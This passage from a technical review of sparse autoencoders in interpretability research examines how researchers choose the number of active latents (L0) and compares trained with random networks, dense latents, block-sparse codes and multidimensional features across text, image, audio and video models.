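For the largest Pythia model, explanation scores from the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance. Explained variance was also often similar for the two. The gap in explanation scores was wider for small models. This agrees with an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who could distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers by such scores.

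But latents from random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens as depth increased, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features.

One reading of the similar scores is that random networks inherit sparse structure from the text. Suppose that an input is a sum of a few features, $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists their strengths and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

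$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same features are active with the same strengths, so the true L0 is unchanged. An SAE could then describe a random network's activations sparsely because the text was already sparse.

Random networks may also create sparsity that isn't present in their inputs. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random MLP and trained SAEs on its outputs. The SAEs could describe the outputs almost equally sparsely whether the inputs were sums of a few features or Gaussian noise. This is evidence that the sparsity comes from the architecture rather than the data, though the result is from a toy network, not a transformer.

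The other reading is that the scores measure too little. A latent that responds only to the word "the" earns a high score because it is easy to explain, but it doesn't show what a network has learned. Dictionary size may make this worse. The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions. For the largest Pythia model, that was 262,144 latents, enough for a separate one for each of the about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The SAE for the smallest model had 32,768 latents, too few for one per token, which may be one reason random networks scored relatively worse there.

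Both readings can be true, since random networks preserve token identity from their inputs, and this raises explanation scores. The control supports this, because scores fell to chance once tokens no longer had consistent vectors.

### Tests that could separate the two readings

To find out whether the scores miss something, researchers need tests that token identity alone can't pass. Heap and colleagues cite an example from Karvonen and colleagues, who found that SAEs on trained transformers extracted meaningful structure from chess games much better than SAEs on random ones. The position on a chessboard depends on the whole sequence of moves, so a latent that identifies only the latest move can't capture it.

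A direct measure of abstraction would help compare trained and random networks on ordinary text. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) proposes a score meant to be higher for latents that depend on context than for those that depend on a single token. In pairs with one latent of each type, the context-dependent latent scored higher 73% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If trained and random networks still had similar scores on this measure, it would be harder to argue that explanation scores had failed to capture a real difference between them.

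Stability is less useful for this purpose. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Unstable latents more often responded to surface details such as fragments of words, and removing them barely harmed the reconstruction. Comparing runs can identify latents that depend on the SAE's random starting point, but a latent for a common word might be perfectly stable even in a random network.

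One could test how much of the structure comes from the text by shuffling the tokens before feeding them to a random network. This would preserve each token's frequency but destroy its context. If explanation scores stayed the same, they would depend on the tokens and not on how language combines them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead randomized parts of the SAE, which tests the explanation method and not the network.

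None of this identifies the best L0. Heap and colleagues used $k = 32$ for nearly all their SAEs and tested $k = 16$ on only one small model. Their result may also be specific to text, where the same token recurs exactly. Two patches of a photograph almost never have identical pixels, so an SAE can't describe an image network with random weights by memorizing a vocabulary.

### Separating data from architecture

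Models for different modalities tend to differ in architecture, training objective and token size, so comparisons between modalities usually change all of these along with the data. The network can affect the result even when the data stay the same, as with HuBERT and Whisper. Testing one model on both images and text doesn't isolate the effect of modality if the model learned text first.

The problem is one of missing measurements. Let $L(d, n)$ be the L0 needed for data $d$ in network $n$, where $n$ includes the architecture, objective and training settings. The usual gap between images and text is the sum of two differences:

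$$L(\text{image}, \text{image}) - L(\text{text}, \text{text}) = \underbrace{L(\text{image}, \text{image}) - L(\text{text}, \text{image})}_{\text{effect of data}} + \underbrace{L(\text{text}, \text{image}) - L(\text{text}, \text{text})}_{\text{effect of network}}$$

Both differences require $L(\text{text}, \text{image})$, the L0 for text in a network built and trained like an image model. Without this value, the observed gap could be divided in any way between the effect of the data and the effect of the network. One could also divide the gap using the L0 for images in a network built and trained like a text model. The two methods give the same answer only if changing the network changes L0 by the same amount for text and images.

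Researchers could run a crossed experiment that trains every combination of architecture, data type and objective from scratch. It would include two or more transformer designs of the same width and depth, data from text, images, audio and video, and at least two objectives that work for all four, such as predicting the next token and predicting hidden tokens. The optimizer, number of training tokens and activation function would stay the same within each comparison, and each combination would need several training runs.

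Token size can't be equal across modalities, but researchers can vary it within each one, from characters to whole words in text, from small to large patches in images and video, and from short to long frames in audio. If images needed more latents than text at every reasonable token size, the choice of token size could not explain the gap. If the numbers of latents needed overlapped, the answer would depend on which token sizes researchers compared.

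The SAEs should share a design and dictionary size, with $k$ varied over a wide range. For each network, before and after training, researchers would record the L0 needed to reach several levels of explained variance and the L0 at which separate SAE runs agree best. If these L0 values differed between modalities in untrained networks of the same design, the difference would come from the inputs and how they are cut into tokens, since neither network would have learned anything. If the difference appeared only after training, and changed with the objective, the data alone could not account for it.

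## Features that are dense or take up several dimensions

L0 counts directions, so it equals the number of concepts on a token only if every concept has one direction and one latent. A concept that needs three directions can add 3 to L0, and a concept present on nearly every token adds 1 to the L0 of each of those tokens without helping to distinguish them. If image models had more concepts of either kind than language models, their L0 could be higher even with the same number of concepts per token.

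### Dense latents in language models

Latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens could be a by-product of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tests this on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers trained a TopK SAE, found the subspace that its dense latents span, and set that part of every activation to zero. A new SAE trained on the altered activations had far fewer dense latents. When the researchers instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents reappeared in the new SAE. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

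The cause therefore lies in the activations, but this doesn't prove that each dense latent matches a dense feature. If many rare features shared a small subspace, removing that subspace would also remove any latent that mixed them. The researchers suspect that some dense latents are such mixtures.

Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent both directions along a line. Usually only one of the two is active at a time, so a pair takes up two dictionary entries but adds at most about 1 to L0.

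The researchers identified six kinds of dense latent:

| Kind | What the latents track |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the predicted token, some of which affect how confident the prediction is |
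| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most |

Latents for sentence position and word type appear mainly in early layers, those for topics in middle layers, and those for the model's output in the final layers. It makes sense for position latents to be dense, because a model needs information about position in the sentence at every token.

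Context-binding latents are harder to count as concepts because they seem to have no fixed meaning. When the researchers strengthened one, the model's text moved towards whatever that latent had marked earlier in the passage. A judge model then compared the new text with examples that had activated the latent. It rated the match unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other passages. The six kinds together cover fewer than half of all dense latents.

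Dense latents can make up a noticeable part of L0. In the last layer, 21 dense alphabet latents were 20% of all dense latents, so there were about 105 in total in a dictionary of 16,384. Each is active on at least 10% of tokens, so they add at least 10 to L0. If their average density were 30%, they would add about 32. Most earlier layers have fewer dense latents.

### Dense latents and clustered directions in DINOv2

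Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Into the Rabbit Hull*) trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on DINOv2, an image model. They used BatchTopK with $k = 8$ and required each latent's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which makes separate training runs agree better. The SAE explained more than 88% of the variance. Its L0 of 8 is lower than the values reported for GPT-2 Small, though Choi and colleagues' SAEs for DINOv2 were more accurate at a higher L0.

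Three latents were active throughout the dataset and encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the picture. They could make up as many as three of the eight latents active on a token. A small $k$ leaves little room for dense latents, so an SAE with a higher L0 might have found more.

Several other observations don't fit the idea that features are rare and nearly perpendicular. Some latents formed opposite pairs, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. The dictionary's directions were more clustered than random ones, and the 100 latents most useful for a task such as depth estimation lay mostly in a small subspace. Within a single picture, the patches' activations formed a connected set with few dimensions, even after the researchers removed positional information.

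They also found "Elsewhere" latents, which are active only when a picture contains a particular object, and then on most of the picture except that object. One is active around a rabbit and switches off if the rabbit is masked. Such a latent can be dense within a picture even if it is active in few pictures. It raises the L0 of background patches, although nothing visible in those patches corresponds to it.

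### Tokens as sums of mixtures

To explain these observations, Fel and colleagues propose that a token is a sum of mixtures of prototypes. A patch of a rabbit's fur might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. Let $S$ be the few groups in use on a token, and let $a_{ij}$ be prototype $j$ in group $i$. The activation is then

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j z_{ij}\,a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1$$

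Under the Minkowski representation hypothesis, a concept is a region around some prototypes, and moving further in one direction eventually leaves the region instead of strengthening the concept. The hypothesis is named after the operation of adding shapes together point by point, called Minkowski addition.

The way transformers work gives the hypothesis some support. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it attends to, with weights that sum to 1, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads. But language models use the same mechanism, so it is no reason to expect images and text to differ. DINOv2's training may make prototypes more likely, because it compares each representation with 128,000 learned prototypes.

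In one test, ten prototypes per picture described the patches with less error than the SAE did. The prototypes had an advantage because the researchers fitted them separately to each picture, whereas the SAE used one dictionary for all the pictures. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

If the hypothesis is right, L0 can be much higher than the number of concepts. A token that uses three groups and mixes four prototypes in each would have an L0 of 12 in an SAE with one latent per prototype. The paper proves that the same set of activations can generally be divided into such groups in more than one way. The activations of one layer then wouldn't determine how many concepts are active, and no SAE trained on them alone could find a true L0.

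### How a block-sparse code works

Block-sparse featurizers, which Fel and colleagues introduced in *Structuring Sparsity* in June 2026, replace the single direction with a block of directions. The main version works as follows:

1. Divide the dictionary into $G$ blocks of $b$ directions each, with the directions in a block at right angles to one another.
2. Project the activation onto each block, which gives $b$ coordinates per block. These can be positive or negative.
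3. Measure each block's strength as the length of its list of coordinates.
4. Keep the $k$ strongest blocks and set all the others to zero.
5. Add up the contributions of the remaining blocks to reconstruct the activation.

If $D_g$ holds the directions of block $g$ and $\gamma$ is a learned scale, the coordinates and the reconstruction are

$$z_g = \gamma\, x D_g^{\top}, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{g \in \text{top } k} z_g D_g$$

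Sparsity limits only the number of active blocks, so the coordinates inside an active block can vary freely. In a block for curves, the length of the coordinate vector would show how strongly a curve is present, and its direction would show which way the curve faces. With one coordinate per block ($b = 1$), the method is almost an ordinary TopK SAE, except that latents can be negative. Two other versions learn a separate encoder, and one of these selects blocks by a threshold instead of a fixed $k$.

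They tested the method on artificial data with 128 factors in 128 dimensions. Half the factors were straight lines and half were curved shapes such as circles and spheres, and each input was the sum of four factors. The score was the share of a factor's variance that its best-matching block could reconstruct. The three versions of the method scored between 0.93 and 0.97, while an ordinary SAE scored about 0.53, even though it could use as many latents per factor as the factor has dimensions. A calculation using the true subspaces scored 0.99.

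Both methods scored lower in an outside test, but the gap between them was about the same. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) used the same kind of data and a fixed block size of 3. The main block-sparse version scored 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an ordinary SAE. Part of the drop may come from tuning, since the original scores were the best from a search over settings. Grouping the SAE's latents after training raised its score to at most 0.65. When some factors tended to occur together, the best grouping method fell to 0.59, while the block-sparse code stayed at 0.77.

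Blocks don't remove the need to choose $k$. With four factors present, setting $k$ to 8 caused every factor to split across several blocks.

### Block size on DINOv3

The factors underlying real activations are unknown, so Fel and colleagues compared block sizes on DINOv3 by description length. This is the number of bits needed to describe an activation accurately enough to explain 80% of the variance. For the main version, blocks of 2 to 4 directions gave the shortest description across dictionary widths and values of $k$.

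Much of the saving comes from having fewer active items to identify. Identifying 20 active blocks out of 16,384 takes about 219 bits. If each block has three directions, the same dictionary has 49,152 single latents, and identifying 60 of them takes about 663 bits. Block coordinates also need a sign, which adds 60 bits, but the block description is still much shorter.

The researchers also measured how many directions each block used. The average was about 3, even when 16 were available. But the exact number is uncertain. In a version with a separate encoder, the best block size ranged from 1 to 3, so single directions sometimes did best. Nearby block sizes did almost as well as the best ones, and the researchers consider only the general advantage of blocks reliable.

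A concept can also take up more directions than it has ways to vary. In the image classifier InceptionV1, one block covered curves at every angle, while ordinary latents each covered a small range of angles. A curve's angle is a single number, but as the curve turned, the activation traced three loops, each in its own two-dimensional plane. All six dimensions were needed to capture 89% of the block's variance.

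### From concepts to active latents

If a visual concept takes up three directions, 20 active concepts can appear as 60 active latents. The dictionary may need six latents per concept, to cover both ends of each direction, but only three of them would be active at a time.

This conversion is only a rough rule, because an SAE can also use many latents that each cover a small region of the concept. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how many this takes. If a feature fills a region of $d$ dimensions and only $k$ latents may be active on it, then to keep the error below a share $\varepsilon$ of its strength, the number of latents must be at least

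$$N \ge C\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the feature and on $k$. Once $k$ reaches $d$, just $d$ directions are enough (if latents can be negative). With one active latent and an error of at most 10%, a circle needs 32 latents and a sphere roughly 480.

An L1 penalty encourages such extra latents. Representing a vector of length 1 halfway between two perpendicular latents takes a strength of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total. A latent pointing in the vector's direction needs a strength of only 1, so using it lowers both the penalty and L0. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that extra directions lower the L1 loss in general, but their proof doesn't cover TopK.

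Twenty concepts with three dimensions each could thus give an L0 from 20, with a very large dictionary, to 60. L0 could be higher still if the SAE uses redundant latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports all three patterns in TopK SAEs trained on artificial curved shapes. At a low $k$, the SAE broke each shape into pieces. At an intermediate $k$, a small set of latents covered the whole shape, and at a high $k$, many redundant latents were active at every point.

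### How much of the gap this could explain

If every image concept had three directions and every text concept had one, L0 would be three times as high for images at the same number of concepts. In the comparison of CLIP and GPT-2 Small, dividing CLIP's 300 to 700 active latents by three leaves 100 to 233, which is still 2 to 12 times the figure for GPT-2. Extra dimensions therefore can't explain the whole gap, much of which probably comes from weak penalties.

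Features that take up several dimensions could explain the roughly twofold difference that Choi and colleagues found between text and images in the most stable L0, but only if image concepts have about twice as many dimensions as text concepts on average. None of these studies measured the number of dimensions in the same way for image and text concepts.

Dense concepts are a less likely explanation. Each adds at most 1 to L0, so a gap of 250 active latents would require at least 250 more dense concepts in the image model. The study of DINOv2 found three, although its low $k$ would have hidden most of the others. One ReLU SAE for CLIP's class token had hundreds of dense latents, but the TopK results suggest that most of them were unnecessary.

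### The same structure in language models

Language models also represent some concepts in several dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that activations for the days of the week form a ring, and that activations for years, temperatures and colours lie on curves or surfaces. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's predictions just as gradually, so the model uses this structure. Five SAE designs spread each concept over more latents than it has dimensions. In Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found that the main contributors to the representation of months were 12 latents in an ordinary SAE and two groups in an SAE built from subspaces.

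The factor of three is therefore probably too high. If text concepts averaged two directions and image concepts three, the extra direction would raise L0 for images by only 50% relative to text.

But these examples don't give an average for text, because the researchers chose concepts they expected to vary continuously. Such concepts may also be rare. If one token in a thousand names a month, an extra direction for months adds only 0.001 to the average L0. Visual properties that vary continuously, such as lighting, can affect almost every patch. In DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found one block that followed the amount of sunlight on all twelve computer-generated objects they tested. Images could therefore have a higher average even if both kinds of model have many such concepts. Text also has common continuous properties, though, such as position in a sentence.

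Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit language and video less well than images, because concepts in language and video may have a different structure, such as one that unfolds over time. They didn't test this.

### The case for single directions

A single latent is easier to interpret than a block because it has one activation value, and researchers can describe it by the inputs that activate it most. Rotating a block's axes leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the axes are arbitrary and researchers need further analysis to find out what varies within the block.

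A block can also combine separate features. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three one-dimensional features in a single block of three directions. They tried mixing blocks of one, two and three directions, but features settled into blocks of the wrong size early in training under every selection rule they tested. On DINOv3 and CLIP, most of the features they examined were split among several blocks. The number of active blocks is therefore not a reliable count of concepts either. A rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together reduced splitting on artificial data, raising the share of well-recovered factors from 77% to 90%.

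Some of the evidence for blocks comes from comparisons that give them an advantage. For example, blocks detected ImageNet categories better than single latents did, but the researchers fitted a separate direction within the block for each category, which isn't possible with a single latent. For GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi's subspaces reduced absorption, where a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs, but made reconstruction less accurate.

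Using single directions also requires fewer assumptions about how many dimensions a concept takes up. Researchers can write any block of three directions as three latents and look for groups among them afterwards, although this works less well when concepts occur together. They can still use an ordinary SAE to compare images with text if they report how its active latents group together as well as how many are active.

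## Sparsity as the researcher's choice

Published L0 values may depend more on researchers' choices than on the data or the network. Researchers may copy a setting that worked before, choose one that suits their purpose, or keep few enough latents active for people to read. If so, a difference in L0 between image and text SAEs needn't reflect a difference between images and text.

### The same settings in every modality

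*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs on language models, gives 20 to 200 as the usual range of L0 for text. Researchers working on other data have often chosen values from the lower part of this range. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) uses $k = 64$ for all of its 520-plus SAEs for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 because the average picture in CUB, a collection of bird photographs, has about 32 labelled attributes.

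| Data | Study | Active latents | How the researchers chose the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Heap and colleagues | 32 | Preset |
| Text | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | About 200 | Search, judged by decoder overlap and probing |
| Text | Karvonen and colleagues | 50–150 | Search from 20 to 1,000, judged by eight tests |
| Text and images | Choi and colleagues | 32, 64 or 128 | Comparison of three preset values |
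| Text and images | Batra and colleagues | 50 | Preset |
| Images | Ro and colleagues | 30 on average | Preset |
| Images | Klotz and colleagues | 32 per image | Number of labelled attributes, then a search over five values |
| Audio | Aparin and colleagues | 50 | Search over five values, judged mainly by reconstruction |
| Audio | Singh and colleagues | 32 or 100 | Adopted from other fields |
| Audio and text | Koriagin and colleagues | 50 | Preset |
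| Video | Dokme and Vishwanath | 64 | Adopted from work on text |
| Video | Tjitrahardja | 32 | Preset |
| Robot control | *Not All Features Are Created Equal* | 64 | Preset |

Eight of the thirteen studies chose a value of 32, 50 or 64. Their tokens range from a piece of a word to a patch of video two frames long, and their networks differ in size and training. If researchers had measured the best value separately for each network, the values would probably vary more. Tjitrahardja lists the fixed value of 32 among the limitations of the V-JEPA 2 study.

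Even when researchers search for the best $k$, they often stick to familiar numbers by doubling it at each step, as in 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. If 32 does best, the true optimum could be 25 or 45, so a difference of less than a factor of two between modalities could easily go unnoticed.

Habit explains the similar values in the table better than it explains the high L0 of the first CLIP SAEs. Joseph and colleagues chose the strength of their L1 penalty, which resulted in 300 to 700 active latents, but they didn't target that range.

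### Which L0 suits which task

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and of the smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs covered seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 from 20 to 1,000. The table shows which L0 tended to give the best results on seven of their eight tests. They name no preferred L0 for the other test, which removes knowledge of biology from the model.

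| Test | What a good SAE makes possible | Best L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | A language model can predict from a short description when a latent is active | Low |
| Sparse probing | A single latent identifies a labelled property, such as positive sentiment | Moderate |
| Spurious correlation removal | Removing a few latents stops a classifier from using gender to guess a profession | Moderate |
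| Absorption | A latent for "starts with S" responds to all such words, with no unexplained exceptions | High |
| Reconstruction | The language model still predicts text well when it runs on the reconstruction | High |
| RAVEL | An edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French | High |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Removing the latents for one category leaves the others recognizable | High |

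Scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation were best at an L0 above 400. A researcher who wants to label latents would therefore choose a much lower L0 than one who wants to edit single facts, even for the same layer of the same model. The gap between these two choices is much wider than the roughly twofold difference Choi and colleagues found between the most stable L0 for images and for text.

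The recommendation of 50 to 150 is a compromise between these tests that depends on how much weight each one gets. Karvonen and colleagues argue against combining the tests into a single score, because the weights would be arbitrary. The range is below the value of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because balancing several uses is a different goal from recovering the network's own features.

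The best L0 also depends on the SAE design. In single-latent probing, moderate values usually did well, but large ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 scored highest. Matryoshka SAEs, in which a small part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activation by itself, led on five of the eight tests at an L0 of 40 to 200, but often lost this lead at higher values. A researcher who compares designs only within the usual L0 range may therefore choose a different one than a researcher who also tests values outside it.

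### A search based on human annotations of images

Klotz and colleagues ran a comparable search for images, using properties that people had labelled. They used two datasets: CUB, which has labels for 312 bird attributes such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill, and COCO, which has labels for 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. They trained SAEs on the class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2, so $k$ is the number of active latents for a whole image.

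They scored the SAEs in two ways. For the matching score, they find up to three latents for each attribute and measure how well the activity of those latents reproduces the human labels. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain accidental matches, so they subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

The second score tests whether the matched latents respond to the attribute itself or only to something that tends to accompany it. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a solid or spotted breast, or a street with or without a car. After checking the edits, they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. Let $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ be the average change in activity of the latents matched to an added attribute, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the change for a removed one, where activity is 1 if any matched latent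 is on and 0 otherwise. The score is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

The score is high if latents switch on when their attribute appears and off when it disappears. For the scenes, only the term for switching off applies, because the edits only remove objects.

Klotz and colleagues then compared five values of $k$ from 8 to 128 in TopK SAEs for CLIP, each with 1,024 latents. For birds, the matching score was highest at 16 and 32 and dropped sharply above that. For scenes, it stayed about the same up to 32 and then fell. The score for edited pictures was highest at 32 for scenes. For birds, it was less consistent, but tended to be best at low values of $k$ and partly recovered at high ones. They conclude that 16 to 32 is the best range.

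A $k$ of 32 did well on birds, where annotators had marked about 32 of 312 attributes per picture, but attribute frequency alone does not explain the result. The average attribute is present in about 10% of the pictures, and the average latent is active that often at a $k$ of about 105. If frequency alone determined the match, single latents would match attributes best near that $k$, but they matched best at 16 to 32.

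The range still depends on what the annotators chose to label. A latent that represents lighting or camera angle doesn't raise an SAE's score if no label covers it. A higher $k$ may add such latents, which don't help match bird attributes but are real features of the network. The search also covered only one dictionary size, and dictionary size can affect the best L0.

The 16 to 32 latents recommended for a whole picture are fewer than the 50 to 150 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend for a single text token. But we can't infer from this whether images need fewer active latents than text, because Karvonen and colleagues' larger dictionaries had 64 times as many latents as those used for images, and their tests measured different abilities.

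### How many concepts people can use

Readability is another reason to keep L0 low. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how many concepts people can handle in one explanation of an image classifier that recognizes types of scene. Each explanation listed labelled concepts with weights. For a bedroom, these included +4.2 for "bed" and −1.5 for "coffee table".

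The researchers recruited 125 people online and assigned them to explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or to a version with ten example pictures and no concepts. For each of ten pictures, participants with concept explanations marked which concepts they could see. All participants then guessed which of four scene types the classifier had chosen.

With 8 concepts, participants recognized 72% of those present. This fell to 61% with 16 concepts and 57% with 32. The median time per picture rose from 17 to 46 seconds, but the time per concept fell from 2.2 to 1.4 seconds. Haste may therefore explain some of the drop in recognition.

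The longer lists neither helped nor harmed participants' guesses. Participants guessed correctly 65% of the time with 8 concepts, 63% with 16 and 64% with 32, compared with 60% for those who saw only example pictures. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Participants also chose between explanations of different lengths, knowing that longer ones matched more of the classifier's decisions. Most (82%) preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying below 32. They note that their participants knew little about machine learning and that developers looking for faults might accept longer explanations.

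Participants had to find each concept in the picture themselves, whereas SAE output shows which latents are active and how strongly, so someone reading it might manage a longer list. But the concepts in this study already had clear names, while a latent's meaning is often uncertain.

### Showing fewer latents than the SAE uses

A network may use more features than a person can read. A researcher can train an SAE with an L0 of 200 and show a reader only the ten strongest latents on a token, or the ten that most affect the model's answer. The choice of ranking matters because a very active latent may only represent something common to most tokens, such as position.

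For most image and video models, researchers have to select which latents to examine, whatever the value of $k$. CLIP ViT-B/32 has 50 tokens per image, so $k = 32$ produces 1,600 activations. Even if each latent were active on ten tokens, 160 different latents would be active in the image. The average video clip in Tjitrahardja's study activated more than a thousand. A low $k$ alone would not have made the description of a clip short enough to read, and Tjitrahardja examined only 20 latents in detail.

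Selecting which latents to display after training also differs from training with a small $k$. If a researcher displays ten of 200 active latents, the other 190 still contribute to the reconstruction and the dictionary stays the same. If the SAE is trained with $k = 10$, it has to learn a dictionary that reconstructs each activation from only ten latents, which can change what each latent represents.

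A display of only the ten strongest latents may not account for the model's answer, because many weak latents can have a large effect together. Researchers can check by removing all the others and measuring how much the answer changes.

### Trained SAEs and partly random ones

Choosing L0 by a score works only if the score measures what an SAE has learned. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether scores do this by training SAEs with some parts kept at or near their random starting values. They used activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and trained each SAE on 500 million tokens. In the "frozen decoder" version, the latents' directions don't change. In the "frozen encoder" version, the encoder's directions don't change, but the thresholds and decoder can learn. In the "soft-frozen decoder" version, each latent's direction can change as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction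 stays at or above 0.8.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Sparse probing here uses one latent, and chance is 0.50. Causal editing is the RAVEL score.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
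| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores can't show whether an SAE has learned meaningful features.

Training did make a difference, though. In tests on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than partly random ones in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

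The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its latents have almost no chance of being able to match an arbitrary feature exactly. But they don't need an exact match to respond to the feature. Suppose that a latent starts in direction $w_0$, perpendicular to a feature $f$. It can move to

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,f$$

without breaking the limit, which gives it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. For two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a typical value is about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a good deal about a feature. With a stricter limit of 0.95, it can still reach 0.31, and the causal editing score fell only to 0.68. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and they did clearly worse on explained variance and causal editing.

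Even so, the results show that choosing L0 by the highest score is risky. Korznikov and colleagues tested five values of L0 from 80 to 320. The soft-frozen SAE's causal editing score reached 0.78 at 320, above the 0.72 to 0.74 of fully trained SAEs with an L0 of 160 or more. A researcher who trusted this score would choose an L0 of 320 and an SAE with mostly random directions. A high L0 may therefore do well on RAVEL in *SAEBench* partly because an edit has a larger number of active latents to change, whatever those latents represent.

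It would be more informative to train a partly random SAE at each L0 and find the L0 at which the fully trained SAE has the largest advantage over it. Korznikov and colleagues measured automated interpretability only at an L0 of 160, so we can't tell from their results whether a low L0 would still score best on that measure in this comparison.

Some scores for image SAEs have the same problem. Klotz and colleagues found that the monosemanticity score, which Dokme and Vishwanath used for video, hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Klotz and colleagues' matching and edited-picture scores were clearly lower for untrained SAEs. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found that the monosemanticity score for image SAEs also depends strongly on which network measures similarity, as in the video study. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn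 Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses this score to compare several values of $k$, including 1, 10 and 20, so its comparison is weak evidence about the best L0.

### The cost of a convenient L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that if a network has sparse features of its own, an SAE with the wrong L0 can mix them. A low L0 chosen for easy reading could then produce a short list of latents that don't match the network's features. Karvonen and colleagues similarly suggest that a low L0 may force several concepts into each latent, which could explain why RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation favour a high L0. Targeted probe perturbation is probably the better evidence for this, since mostly random directions also did well on RAVEL at high L0.

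The right L0 doesn't guarantee the right features either. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave every SAE the correct L0 and dictionary size. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, mainly the most common features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso succeeded with BatchTopK on much easier data, which had fewer features than dimensions.

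Researchers' freedom to choose L0 depends on what they want from the SAE. They can decide how many latents to show, how to rank them and how accurate a description they need. If they want to detect something, such as a false statement or a bird's striped breast, they can also use whatever L0 works best on new examples, and mixed latents may do no harm.

Researchers have much less freedom if they want to find the network's own features. If such features exist, the network, layer, SAE design and dictionary size determine which L0 recovers them best, so researchers can't set it by habit or by how many concepts a person can read. For image, audio and video models, nobody has an estimate as direct as the one for Gemma 2 2B, so a published $k$ of 32 or 64 is a training setting, not a count of the network's features.
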